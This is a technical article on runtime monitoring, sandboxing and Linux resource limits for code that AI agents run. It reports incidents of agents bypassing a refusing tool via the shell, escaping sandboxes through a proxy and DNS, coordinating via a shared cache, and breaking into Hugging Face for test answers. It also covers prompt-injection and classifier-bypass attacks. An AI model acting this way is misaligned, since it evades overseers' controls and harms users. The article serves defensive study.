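# Runtime monitoring of code that AI agents run: resource limits, timeouts and behavioural tracing

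## Agent-written code, the operating system and the runtime monitor

Runtime monitoring means observing a program while it runs and, where necessary, slowing it down, refusing one of its actions or stopping it. Operating systems have done some of this since the 1960s, mainly to protect the users of a shared machine from each other. Runtime monitoring is now also used on code that AI agents write. An agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. A coding agent often writes a program and runs it at once, and often nobody has read the program first. The program may exist for only a few seconds, for example when the agent writes a script to count the errors in a log file and then deletes it.

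The model's text passes through several pieces of software before anything changes on the disk. A monitor can be placed at any of them, and its position largely determines what it can detect and prevent.

### From a tool call to a system call

A language model produces text and cannot run anything. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), an account of OpenAI's hosted agents, explains that the model proposes a tool call and the platform executes it. A tool call is a structured request to act, for instance to edit a file or run a shell command. The harness is the software around the model that runs these requests and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. Its shell tool takes a command, a working directory and a timeout. The harness runs the command, appends the output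 to the conversation and queries the model again. It repeats this loop, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a message to the user instead of another tool call.

Suppose the model requests `python check.py`, where `check.py` is a script it wrote a minute earlier. The harness starts a shell, the program that interprets command lines. The running shell is a process, an instance of a program with its own memory and identifying number. The shell starts Python in the two steps that the textbook chapter *Fork and Exec* is named after. It copies itself (fork), and the copy then replaces its contents with the Python interpreter (exec). The new process is a child of the shell and can start children of its own, so a single tool call may grow into a tree of processes, of which the harness started only the root.

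The shell and the interpreter cannot reach the disk or the network directly. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls both, along with memory and the creation of processes. A program has to request access through a system call, which Ubuntu's *syscalls* manual page describes as the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel. One system call opens a file, another loads a new program, and another connects to a remote machine. The kernel checks whether the process has permission and then either carries out the request or returns an error code. In a typical case from *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a request to find and fix a bug in a login module leads to system calls that open the source files, load a compiler and start the tests. The results go from the kernel to the interpreter, and then as printed text through the harness into the model's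 next input.

Much of this happens inside a container, which is a group of processes with its own view of files, other processes and the network. A container still shares the host machine's kernel, while a virtual machine has its own. Both can serve as a sandbox, an isolated environment that fixes in advance which files, hosts and devices a program can reach. A sandbox may not cover every tool an agent uses. Bolin notes that the Codex CLI sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, and that tools from external servers must provide their own protection.

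A monitor gets different information at the tool call than at the system call. At the tool call, it can see the command line and perhaps the model's explanation of it, but a command such as `python check.py` doesn't show what the script does. At the system call, it can see the files and connections the script uses but not their purpose. Zheng and colleagues call this the semantic gap. From the kernel, an agent writing a data-analysis script looks the same as a hijacked agent writing malware. The gap also affects monitors at the tool call. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a tool-call check for the project rule "run the tests before committing" misses a commit made inside a script the agent wrote earlier.

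### Before the run, around it and during it

Static analysis examines code without running it and can reason about every execution a program might have, including those nobody has tried. For a sandbox, the operator also makes decisions in advance, choosing what the program can reach, and those choices stay fixed whatever the program does. A runtime monitor makes decisions at each step while the program runs, based on what has happened so far.

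*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) defines this last approach precisely. An execution monitor watches the steps of a program and terminates it when it is about to violate a policy. Schneider's example is a policy that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. A sandbox can block access to files or the network, but many useful programs need both. Static analysis would have to prove that no path through the code leads from a read to a send, which is infeasible if the script downloads part of its code at run time. The monitor needs only one bit of memory, which records whether the program has read a file. It permits everything until the first read, and everything except a send after that.

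A monitor of this kind, however, has no information about future steps. Schneider shows that it can enforce a policy only if every violation becomes definite after a finite number of steps. Such policies are safety properties, which require that some identifiable bad thing never happens. A requirement that a program eventually release a resource is not a safety property, because an unfinished run might still comply later. Adding a sixty-second deadline makes it one, because any violation is definite once the deadline passes. Timeouts are enforceable for this reason, but they are blunt because the monitor cannot distinguish a program that will never finish from one that needed sixty-two seconds.

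In practice operators combine these defences. A sandbox limits the harm the code can do, and a monitor decides which of the actions still possible inside the sandbox to allow. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division, with the isolated environment providing a place to stop an action and a separate decision determining which actions to stop. Resource limits have features of both, because the operator sets a number beforehand and the kernel compares it with actual use during the run. On Linux, the kernel does this mostly through control groups (cgroups), which count and limit the combined resource use of a set of processes.

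### Where the harm comes from

Ordinary programming mistakes are probably the most common source of trouble. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, measured 144 runs of software-engineering tasks with two small models. In 85% of the tasks with one model and 97% with the other, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and in one case 56 times. Memory from earlier attempts often stayed in use, up to 502 megabytes. Each command was reasonable on its own, but on a machine that many agents share, their combined use can leave too few resources for the other agents.

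An agent may also pursue a legitimate task by forbidden means. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all connected to the same model. Gemini CLI's file-writing tool refuses to write outside the project's directory. In all five runs, the model wrote the file anyway through a shell command, and in four of them it did so after the file tool had refused. No attacker was involved. It is debatable whether this was disobedience, because the refusal reached the model as an ordinary error message, and working around errors is much of what a coding agent does. Five runs is also a small sample, and the paper puts the lower end of the 95% interval for "five out of five" at 57%.

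In prompt injection, an adversary hides instructions in content that the agent reads to redirect it from the user's task. In a test by Zheng and colleagues with the AgentSight monitor, a user asked an agent to download and build a program. The program's README file pointed to a web page, where hidden text led the agent to read the system's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server, actions disguised as a step of the build.

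When a monitor enforces a fixed rule, it hardly matters whether a violation comes from a mistake or an attack, because both reach the monitor as system calls. But a buggy script does not look for gaps in the monitor, while an agent under pressure to finish may stumble on one, and an attacker who knows the defence can search for one. Good results against runaway test suites therefore do not show that a monitor would hold against an injection.

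### The requirements for a reference monitor

The standard for judging such mechanisms dates back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then the main defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine. The report considered a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run arbitrary programs, and concluded that the defence has to be in whatever controls the execution of those programs. The same description fits an AI agent that writes and runs code, except that the agent need not be malicious.

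Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. It must always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough that analysis and tests can cover it completely. Anderson's report assessed a commercial system of the day against these requirements. Most of the system's supervisor program ran with the hardware's memory checks suspended, so the checks were not always invoked, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions the supervisor was too large for anyone to verify.

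The requirement that a monitor be "always invoked" is the hardest to meet for agent-written code. A check inside one tool applies only to requests that go through that tool, and an agent that can write programs can produce the same effect another way. Li and colleagues confirmed this in runs where a fixed script replaced the model. In the most permissive mode of all three agents, a shell command could write outside the project's directory. They still grade interception of tool calls as non-bypassable in their audit of defences, but only for the path the check covers, which is a major limitation for a coding agent with a shell. The remedy is to place the check where all paths meet. In the Kairos system of Hempel and colleagues, the agent runs in a small virtual machine with the monitor at its edge, so tool calls and self-written scripts reach the monitor as the same file and network operations.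 The choice of event to check matters even in the kernel. The ActPlane system of Zheng and colleagues can forbid the program `git` by name, but a home-made Git client would evade such a rule. Its file writes and network connections would still be visible.

To be tamper-proof, a monitor must be kept separate from everything the agent can write to. In 1972, a user needed a flaw in the operating system to switch off the controls. A coding agent typically runs under the same user account as its harness, so any program the agent writes can access the harness's settings as ordinary files. Li and colleagues found that each of the three agents, in its most permissive mode, could overwrite its own settings file. They showed only that the file is writable, not that the altered settings take effect. A rule in the prompt is even weaker, because it reaches the model in the same stream of text as the content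 it is supposed to control. ActPlane meets the requirement by having a privileged process load the enforcement code and the operator's rules before the agent starts. The agent can write to neither. It may later add rules for itself, but it cannot loosen the ones it inherited.

The requirement that a monitor be small enough to verify suits agent-written code, because an agent produces new programs all day and nobody can verify them all, whereas the monitor stays the same and needs verifying only once. But current systems are weakest on this requirement. A monitor inside the Linux kernel depends on the correctness of tens of millions of lines of code, so Zheng and colleagues exclude a compromised kernel from the threats ActPlane defends against. A language model that judges the agent's actions cannot meet the requirement at all, because no test of the model is complete. Hempel and colleagues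 use one but limit the damage it can do. A fixed policy allows or refuses the actions it covers, the model's answer is used only for the rest, and an unreadable answer counts as a refusal.

### Observing, blocking and terminating

AgentSight only observes what an agent does and cannot undo it. It records events through eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur, and a second language model then examines the record. In the README test, it reconstructed the whole attack, including the final transmission, but by then the account list had already been sent. The operator can still use the record to see which passwords to change and which files to restore.

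To block an operation, the monitor must act before the kernel carries it out. The program then receives an error and continues. Blocking does not undo what the program has already done. If a script has read a secret key and the monitor blocks only the attempt to send it, the key is still in the script's memory and may end up in the text the model reads next. The agent can also try another route, as the Gemini CLI runs showed. Zheng and colleagues attach a reason to each refusal, such as a reminder to run the tests first, because an agent that receives only an error code has to guess why it was blocked.

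Terminating a process stops it from doing anything further. This almost completely fixes excessive memory use, because the kernel reclaims the process's memory. It does little for damaged files, which stay as they were when the process ended, sometimes half written. Termination also has to reach the right processes. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code's stop command reported success while the process it was meant to end kept running.

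None of these responses reverses what has already left the machine, so some designs delay the effect instead. Hempel and colleagues illustrate their system, Kairos, with a setup guide that tells an agent to install a Git hook, a script that runs automatically at every commit. Many honest guides do the same, so the policy cannot determine whether the write is malicious when it occurs. Kairos sends the write to a copy that only the agent can see and lets the work continue. When the agent commits, the hook runs and tries to send out the user's private key. The policy blocks the transmission, and on this evidence the monitor also discards the hook, which was never in the user's real directory.

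File changes suit this treatment because a copy is easy to discard. Network requests are harder to handle because they can't be recalled once sent. If the agent doesn't need the answer, the monitor can hold the request and supply a stand-in reply for the time being. If the agent does need it, the monitor has to decide whether to allow the request before it leaves. The model's context doesn't roll back either, so it may still contain the stand-in reply to a request that the monitor never sent. The monitor has to tell the agent that the request wasn't sent, or the agent will base its next steps on something that did not happen.

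## What static analysis and sandboxes leave undecided

A monitor would rarely face such decisions if someone could establish what a program will do before it runs. This is easy for some programs. An analyser can prove that a script which adds two numbers and prints the sum will neither hang nor delete anything. But no method works for every program, and code that an agent writes and runs within seconds is often hard to analyse.

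### The limits of any checker

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever end. This question is called the halting problem. Suppose a checker always answered it correctly. A programmer could then write a program that gives its own text to the checker, loops forever if the answer is "it stops", and stops if the answer is "it loops". The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no such checker can exist.

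In 1953, Henry Rice extended the undecidability of the halting problem to any property that depends on what a program does rather than how its text looks, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Under Rice's theorem, sending the password file to an outside server is such a property. If any program that sends nothing is given a last line that sends the file, the new program sends it exactly when the original finishes. A perfect detector of the sending would therefore also solve the halting problem.

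An analyser can still be right about most programs, but these theorems mean that its designer must choose which errors it will make. An analyser that never passes a harmful program must reject some harmless ones or leave them without a verdict, and one that never rejects a harmless program must let some harmful ones through. The theorems apply to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle one could follow a run until a state recurs, but this is impractical because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states.

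None of this matters much for a twenty-line script that counts errors in a log file. The usual difficulty is that the analyser is given only part of the code that will run, or that the text it is given doesn't determine which part will run.

### Code that is missing at the time of the check

Python and similar languages let a program assemble text and run it as code. If the text comes from a server, analysing the code requires the server's reply, which may change between the check and the run. A static analyser can flag any use of this feature, but legitimate programs use it too, including parts of Python's standard library.

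Dependencies hide more code than this. Docker, which sells container software, describes an attack through poisoned versions of Nx, a JavaScript build tool. The package was usually several levels down in the dependency tree, and the install command looked ordinary. A script ran automatically after installation and read credentials on the machine through an AI command-line tool that the developer had already authorised. The malicious code exited immediately on Windows, so a trial run there would have shown nothing.

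Even complete code that looks harmless can do harm if it runs in the wrong folder. The software developer Willison reports a test from August 2026 in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked the auto mode of Claude Code, where a classifier approves or refuses the agent's commands. The agent unpacked an archive and ran code that imported a standard Python module. Python then ran a file from the archive in place of another module that the import needed. Rehberger put the success rate at 80%. That rate is for one attack on one classifier and doesn't show how often the classifier misses malicious code in general. The attack shows the weakness of judging a command by its text, since the harmful code was in a neighbouring file. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, keeping credentials out of it and monitoring the agents.

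Lists of safe commands have a similar weakness. In an attack on Snowflake's Cortex agent, since fixed, the agent ran a command without asking the user because the command began with a program on the safe list. But the shell also evaluated a second command inside it. Willison prefers to assume that any command can do whatever its process is allowed to do, and to enforce the limits outside the agent.

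A scanner can also find the problem too late. During an evaluation in 2026, one of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Automated scanners got it removed an hour later, but 15 real systems had already run it.

A checker can accept only code that it can fully analyse, instead of searching for bad code. Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues at the bank Capital One took this approach in *STELP* (2026). Their engine parses a Python program and rejects it if it contains anything outside a subset of the language that the operator has chosen. It then executes the accepted program statement by statement, with added controls such as timeouts on calls to external tools. To test the engine, the researchers had a language model insert twelve kinds of flaw into 164 harmless samples from HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Human annotators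 discarded the failed attempts, which left 470 unsafe samples, including 201 with resource flaws such as an endless loop, a deadlock or a list that grows without bound. STELP blocked all 470 and correctly ran 98.1% of the harmless samples, all but about three.

This is a good result for simple code under a strict configuration. It is not a miss rate for static scanners, because the engine combines a check before the run with controls during it. The 98.1% also doesn't show how much the strict configuration limits the code that can run. To test whether STELP computes correct answers, Shinde and colleagues selected 361 samples compatible with their configuration. A coding agent that installs packages and starts compilers would probably need operations outside such a subset in most of its tasks, and the operator would then have to widen the subset or refuse the work.

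### Harm inside the permitted area

A sandbox restricts code without anyone having to predict what the code will do. For example, the code cannot open a file that the sandbox doesn't contain. But it can still do harm with the resources its task requires.

Files are the clearest case. Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, discusses research that Pillar Security published in July. Without leaving its sandbox, an agent writes a file in the project folder, as it is permitted to do, and a trusted program outside later reads the file and runs a command from it. The Git hook that Hempel and colleagues used to illustrate Kairos works the same way. An operator can make files read-only if other programs execute them, but has to know which files those are, and development tools keep adding new ones.

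Similarly, a list of permitted hosts doesn't restrict what the agent does on those hosts. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, gives the example of an agent at a gym whose operator had limited the endpoints it could call, but not the people whose reservations it could act on. A sandbox cannot distinguish a request about one's own booking from a request about a stranger's, because both go to the same address. Unless the operator adds a quota, a program may also use all the processors inside the sandbox indefinitely.

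What a sandbox allows may also differ from what its operator intended. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) checks this by running 51 small Python tests inside a sandbox, each attempting something malicious code might try. Nineteen of the tests collect information about the machine, 17 manipulate files, and 15 contact outside services or try something destructive, such as filling the disk. On a running instance of Dyff, a platform for assessing AI models, the tests largely confirmed that the configuration was sound, but they also found exposed environment variables, which often hold passwords and keys. Dyff's operators had considered untrusted code, but many others have not, if an industry survey that Rabin and colleagues cite is right that 76% of Docker containers run with elevated privileges.

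Alderson criticises two such errors at OpenAI. A filter blocked the type of web request that normally uploads data, on the assumption that agents then couldn't write anything to the internet, but other types of request can also carry data out. OpenAI had also allowed access to the entire domain of a cloud storage service, which many unrelated customers share, and the agents got out through it. An operator can avoid the second error by allowing individual storage accounts instead of the whole domain. Alderson concedes that OpenAI has not explained why it chose this configuration.

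Finally, the software that forms the boundary has flaws of its own. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) endorses a finding by the security firm Trail of Bits, which had the model GPT 5.6-Cyber attack an ordinary virtual machine. The model succeeded so often that the firm's author no longer considers an off-the-shelf virtual machine sufficient for agents with strong hacking skills. Each feature, even a display, adds code that the agent can attack. Removing unneeded features helps, but the remaining code may still contain an undiscovered flaw.

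### Green's argument about shared channels

*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, by the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), begins with events at OpenAI in which most of these weaknesses appeared together. From about April 2026, agents in the company's training and evaluation systems looked for a way onto the internet. Their only permitted exit was a proxy that fetched software packages. By late May they had found a chain of previously unknown flaws in the proxy, and soon they were using it as a message board to divide up work. They later broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test.

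Green's argument concerns the message board more than the break-in. A worm, meaning an attack that spreads by itself, needs a text that hijacks an agent and an agent that passes the text on. In a passage quoted by Willison, Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes during training runs left instructions for each other in a shared package cache, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. The same ingredients exist outside the laboratory, where personal agents deployed by different people could pass instructions through email, Slack or shared documents. Green adds that OpenAI researchers have shown that models will pass on self-replicating injections, although nobody has yet observed one in the wild.

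The security expert Thomas Ptacek finds the OpenAI case less dramatic. In a comment that Willison also quotes, he argues that an openly available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could escape and attack in this way on most networks, and that the incident surprises people only because they assume OpenAI's sandboxes are sounder than they are. He may well be right about the escape, which depended on flaws in the proxy, but his argument applies less well to the worm. Two agents that exchange email for their owners can pass on a harmful instruction without exploiting a flaw, and even a perfect sandbox around each would leave email open because their work requires it.

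Monitoring can fill the gap only if someone acts on what it detects. According to Green, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent posting to the message board in late May and did nothing. The company acted more than a month later, on July 4 and 5, after the agents' traffic had crashed the proxy.

### What a monitor can enforce

Execution monitors can enforce only safety properties, a limit that Schneider derives from what they can observe. In general, a policy may be any condition on the whole set of runs a program can produce, where a run is a finite or infinite sequence of steps. But a monitor follows a single run, so any policy it enforces must be a test that each run passes or fails separately. Because the monitor cannot look ahead, it has to stop the program as soon as it would reject the run so far, even if later steps would have corrected the problem. It also has to reject a bad run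 after finitely many steps, or it never rejects it.

These conditions combine into one formula. Write G for the set of acceptable runs, σ for a run, σ[..i] for its first i steps and τ for any continuation. Then G is a safety property if, for every run σ,

σ ∉ G ⇒ ∃i ∀τ ∈ Ψ: σ[..i]τ ∉ G

By Schneider's theorem, an execution monitor can enforce a policy only if every run that violates it does so by some finite point, after which nothing the program does can make the run acceptable.

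The policy "The program terminates" fails this test. Here G contains all finite runs, so an endless run violates the policy, but the program could still exit after any finite beginning of that run. "The program terminates within 60 seconds" passes, because once a run has gone past the deadline, nothing it does later can make it comply.

The converse of the theorem is false, because a monitor cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's counterexample is the rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A monitor cannot enforce this rule because stopping the program does not stop the clock. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues therefore distinguish actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks. A monitor can still enforce a 60-second timeout by ending the run before the tick that would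 exceed the limit, but it cannot guarantee that a script will deliver its answer within 60 seconds, because killing the script produces no answer.

Some useful rules fail Schneider's condition only because his monitors can only end the run. *More Enforceable Security Policies* examines monitors that can also suppress an action while the program continues, or insert actions of their own. An edit automaton is a monitor that can do both. Suppose a script has to update ten files, and the rule is that it must update all of them or none. After three writes the rule is broken, but seven more would satisfy it, so the rule is not a safety property. A monitor that can only terminate would have to end the run before the first write. An edit automaton holds the writes back and carries them out together when the tenth arrives. If the script crashes after the third, the files remain as they were. The private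 copy in Kairos relies on the same idea. Holding back every write until the script exits would also keep an endless script from changing the real files, but not from taking up processor time.

Neither kind of monitor can enforce an information-flow policy exactly. Two scripts might each read a customer's record and then send one digit to a permitted host. The first always sends 0, while the second sends 1 if the customer is in debt and 0 otherwise. For a customer without debts, both scripts leave identical traces, but only the second reveals something about the record. The difference lies in what each script would have sent if the record had been different, which the trace of a single run doesn't show. Schneider concludes that a monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that implies the absence of leaks, such as "send nothing after reading the record". This rule would also stop the harmless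 script. Provenance labels, which mark data that a secret may have influenced, are more precise but can also lead a monitor to block harmless scripts.

### One script and three defences

The practical consequences are easier to follow in one small program. Suppose a user asks an agent which payments in a table add up to a certain invoice, and wants the result in the company's cloud storage. The agent writes roughly this:

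```
install("table-tools")
run(decode(config["setup"]))
for subset in all_subsets(payments):
    compare(subset, invoice)
upload("result.csv", "storage.example.com")
```

The second line executes encoded text from a configuration file that came with the project. A static scanner, a sandbox with a list of permitted hosts, and a system-call monitor would handle the steps as follows.

| Step | Scanner | Sandbox | Monitor |
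|---|---|---|---|
| Install the package | Finds the package's name and, with more work, the published code of its dependencies | Permits the download, since the package index is on the list | Records the processes the installer starts, the files they open and the hosts they contact |
| Run the decoded text | Flags that the script runs text as code, and can examine the text only if it finds and decodes it | Gives the new code the same access as the rest | Records the system calls the text leads to, without needing to decode it |
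| Loop over the subsets | Finds a loop whose length depends on the table | Permits it, unless the operator has set a quota | Registers growing processor time and almost no system calls |
| Upload the result | Finds a file name and a host | Permits it, since the host is on the list | Records the connection, the amount of data and the files the process read earlier |

The loop always ends, so the halting problem is not relevant here. A table of n payments has 2^n subsets. If the script checks a million of them per second, 20 payments take about one second and 40 take almost 13 days. A scanner may correctly warn that the time grows exponentially, but without the table it cannot determine whether the script will take a second or several days. The monitor doesn't need to determine this, because it measures the time the script has used and stops the script at a limit.

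A monitor that watches system calls can detect only some of what the decoded text does. If the text opens a private key, the monitor receives the request to open that file, however many layers of encoding came before. But no system call reveals a change made only to values in the interpreter's memory, such as the amounts in the payments table. Only checks inside the interpreter could detect that.

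The upload is the hardest step to judge. The rule against sending after reading would block it, but the script has to read the table to do its job. A narrower rule could forbid uploads only after the script has read something outside the project folder. The rule's author must still identify every way of sending a message, including the obscure ones, as Schneider warns about the same example. Green reports one such case from September 2026, in which an OpenAI agent reached a remote chatbot through DNS, the service that translates host names into addresses. A rule about uploads would have to cover name lookups too, or the sandbox would have to answer them only for permitted hosts.

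### Harm that cannot occur

In the same example, a monitor that only records events would report the theft of the key after the upload. Keeping the key out of the sandbox would have prevented the theft. Where such prevention is possible, it is better than detection, and it doesn't depend on anybody reading an alert.

Static analysis can offer the same certainty for some policies. Schneider notes that a rule needs no enforcement during the run if an analyser proves that the program cannot violate it. In proof-carrying code, the supplier attaches a proof to the program, and the recipient's machine checks the proof before running it. Undecidability is less of an obstacle because checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and a program without a valid proof doesn't run. For certain rules and languages, a compiler can produce the proof automatically. A proof also covers branches that a program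 seldom takes. If a script deletes a folder only on the last day of the year, a monitor cannot observe the deletion until that day.

Sandboxes protect best when the operator can keep valuable assets out of them entirely. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do, and notes that the possible damage grows as agents gain capabilities and access. The company uses sandboxes, virtual machines and network controls to strictly limit what an agent can reach. Credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a careless user, a model finding an unexpected workaround or an attacker.

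An agent often needs a credential, though, and Willison describes how Deno Sandbox, a hosted product from February 2026, keeps the real key outside the sandbox. The code inside receives a meaningless placeholder. When it sends a request to a host the operator has approved for that key, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key. A hijacked script can therefore print, store or upload the placeholder without exposing the key. It can still send harmful requests to the approved host, and the proxy will add the real key to those too.

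## Kernel limits on memory, processor time, processes and disk

A script can use up the machine's resources even if the key is kept out of the sandbox. The loop over subsets of payments needs no credential or unusual file, yet with 40 payments it could occupy a processor core for almost 13 days. The operator needs resource limits to restrain it. Besides cgroups, Linux has an older mechanism for setting these limits, which counts each process's use separately.

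When a program reaches a limit, the kernel refuses the request, slows the program down or kills it. If the kernel refuses the request, the program receives an error and can try a smaller one. A slowed program takes longer to run but is otherwise unaffected. A killed program has no chance to save its work, and whoever started it may not learn why it ended.

### Limits on a single process

A harness can set limits with the system call `setrlimit` just before it starts a command. The Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)* describes more than a dozen. `RLIMIT_AS` caps the memory addresses a process may reserve, and a request beyond the cap fails with an error. `RLIMIT_FSIZE` caps the size of any file the process writes. `RLIMIT_CPU` caps processor time in seconds. When the process reaches the lower value, called the soft limit, the kernel starts sending it a signal every second. The signal normally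 ends the program, but the program may catch it and continue until the kernel kills the process at the upper value, called the hard limit. An unprivileged process can lower its hard limit but not raise it, so the agent's code cannot undo what the harness has set.

Every child process inherits its own copy of the limits, so they don't cap the total that a command uses. Suppose the harness allows 1 gigabyte of memory and 60 seconds of processor time, and the command is a test runner that starts 20 workers. Together the 21 processes can use 21 gigabytes and 21 minutes without any of them exceeding its limits. `RLIMIT_NPROC` limits the number of processes, but it counts every process under the same user account. If several agents share an account, a runaway script in one can prevent another from starting a compiler. The kernel also doesn't enforce this limit for the root user, and many containers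 run their programs as root.

A tight `RLIMIT_AS` cap also stops harmless programs whose language runtimes reserve far more address space than they use. Linux still accepts `RLIMIT_RSS`, which was meant to limit the physical memory a process occupies, but the setting has had no effect since version 2.4.30.

### Counting a tree of processes

Cgroups solve the problem with the test runner. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's documentation of the current cgroup version, explains that every process belongs to exactly one cgroup and that a new process starts in its parent's. If the harness puts the shell for a tool call into a cgroup, everything the shell starts, directly or through its descendants, counts towards that cgroup's usage too.

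Cgroups form a tree. Each appears as a directory, and the operator sets a limit by writing a number to a file in that directory. A limit applies to everything below it in the tree, and a lower cgroup can only add restrictions. For example, an operator might allow an agent 4 gigabytes of memory in total and each of its commands 1 gigabyte. To move a process out of its cgroup, a program without root privileges needs write access to a file in a cgroup above both the old cgroup and the new one, which the operator doesn't grant.

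Every limit starts at "max", which means no limit, and Docker's *Resource constraints* warns that a container has no resource limits by default.

The main settings differ in what the kernel counts and how it reacts when a limit is reached. Filesystem quotas limit disk space, which cgroups do not.

| Setting | What the kernel counts | What it does at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| `memory.high` | Program data, cached file data, some kernel data and network buffers | Slows the processes and reclaims memory |
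| `memory.max` | The same | Reclaims what it can, then kills |
| `cpu.max` | Running time within each period | Pauses the processes until the next period |
| `pids.max` | Processes and threads | Refuses to create another |
| `io.max` | Bytes and operations per second on one disk | Delays reads and writes |
| Disk quota | Stored data and number of files | Refuses more |

### Processor time and processes

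`cpu.max` holds two numbers in microseconds, a quota and a period. With a quota of 50,000 and a period of 100,000, the processes in the cgroup share half a core's worth of processor time. The Linux kernel documentation's *CFS Bandwidth Control* explains that the kernel stops the group's threads once they have used the quota and lets them run again when the next period begins. A single busy thread can therefore run for 50 milliseconds of every 100, while four busy threads on four cores use up the quota in 12.5 milliseconds and wait for the remaining 87.5. A group may briefly exceed its quota, typically by at most a millisecond per processor, but its average over a longer time stays within the limit.

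Such a cap protects the other programs on the machine but doesn't end the one it slows. At half a core, the loop over 40 payments takes more than 25 days instead of almost 13. Stopping it early requires a limit on total time. If the operator only wants to share the machine fairly, `cpu.weight` wastes less processor time. Two busy cgroups with weights of 100 and 300 receive a quarter and three quarters of the processor time they compete for, and either can use all of it while the other is idle.

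The limit on processes exists mainly because of fork bombs, programs that keep starting copies of themselves. An attacker can write one deliberately, but a script that calls itself by mistake has the same effect. If every copy starts one more copy at each step and none exits, a single process becomes 2^9 = 512 processes after nine steps and more than a million after twenty. With `pids.max` at 512 and nothing else in the cgroup, the first nine steps succeed, and the kernel refuses all 512 requests in the tenth. If the shell that launched the program is also in the cgroup, it counts towards the limit, so one of the 256 requests in the ninth step fails.

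A memory limit might not stop a fork bomb in time, because Heo notes that the bomb is likely to exhaust the available process IDs first. A new process shares its parent's memory until one of them changes something, so hundreds of copies of a small program can use little memory.

The refusal leaves the 512 existing processes in place. They can keep trying to create more, which uses processor time, so `pids.max` works best together with `cpu.max`. Nothing else in the cgroup can start a process either. If the agent tries to list a directory from a shell there, it gets the message "Resource temporarily unavailable". The agent may well take "temporarily" literally and try again, but the error will persist until someone kills the copies.

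### Memory

The kernel usually can't enforce a memory limit by refusing a request. When a program asks for memory, Linux normally reserves only the addresses, then supplies the memory page by page as the program first writes to each page. Such a write is an ordinary instruction, not a system call, so the kernel can't return an error and has to either find a free page or stop the program.

When a cgroup's memory use reaches `memory.max`, the kernel first tries to reclaim memory that the cgroup already holds. It can usually drop file data kept to speed up later reads without harm, and it can move program data to swap space on the disk if the operator has provided any. If it cannot reduce usage, it carries out an out-of-memory kill. Above `memory.high`, the kernel slows the processes down and reclaims memory aggressively. Exceeding this threshold never triggers a kill, and in extreme conditions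 usage can still rise past it. Heo recommends `memory.high` as the main control, combined with an outside program that watches the cgroup and either grants more memory or ends the work.

Suppose a Python script starts at 20 megabytes and adds 10 megabytes to a list every 10 milliseconds. The operator has set `memory.high` to 400 megabytes and `memory.max` to 500, with no swap space. The script reaches 400 megabytes after 38 steps, or about 0.4 seconds, and the next step takes it over `memory.high`. The kernel can reclaim little memory because the list is still in use, so it makes the script wait. If the waiting stretches each step to one second, the script needs ten more seconds to reach 500 megabytes, and the kernel kills it at step 49.

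The script would have run for only half a second with the hard limit alone. The soft limit added ten seconds in which a monitor could pause the script, raise the limit or warn the agent. Without the hard limit, the script would have kept running slowly and holding its memory until someone noticed.

When a cgroup runs out of memory, the kernel kills one process by default. In a test run with a coordinator and eight workers, that may be a worker, and the coordinator may then wait for a result that will never come. If the operator sets `memory.oom.group` to 1, the kernel kills every process in the cgroup except any with special protection. If the harness shares a cgroup with the command, this ends the agent's session along with the tests. The harness and the commands should therefore run in sibling cgroups, with the total limit set on their parent.

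### Disk traffic and disk space

`io.max` limits how fast a cgroup reads from and writes to a disk, in bytes or operations per second. The kernel delays reads and writes that exceed the limit. This keeps one agent from making the disk unusable for the others, but it doesn't limit how much the agent stores. At 10 megabytes per second, a script that writes an endless log still fills 100 gigabytes in under three hours. `RLIMIT_FSIZE` doesn't limit the total either, because it applies to each file separately and a script can write many files.

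Disk quotas limit total disk use. The Linux kernel documentation's *Quota subsystem* describes separate limits on the space used and on the number of files and directories. The limit on number is necessary because a million empty files take up little space but can use up the entries in which the filesystem records them. Each limit has a soft and a hard version. A user may exceed the soft limit for a grace period without being slowed down, but only a user with special privileges can exceed the hard limit. If the user is still over the soft limit on space when the grace period ends, the kernel refuses further space until they delete enough to get back under it.

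Ordinary disk quotas apply to a user or a group, so agents under one account would again share a limit. Oracle's *About Disk Quotas* describes project quotas, which apply to a directory and so suit an agent's working folder better. Operators set quotas separately for each filesystem, so temporary files need their own quota if they are on a different filesystem from the project.

### The list of six-character strings

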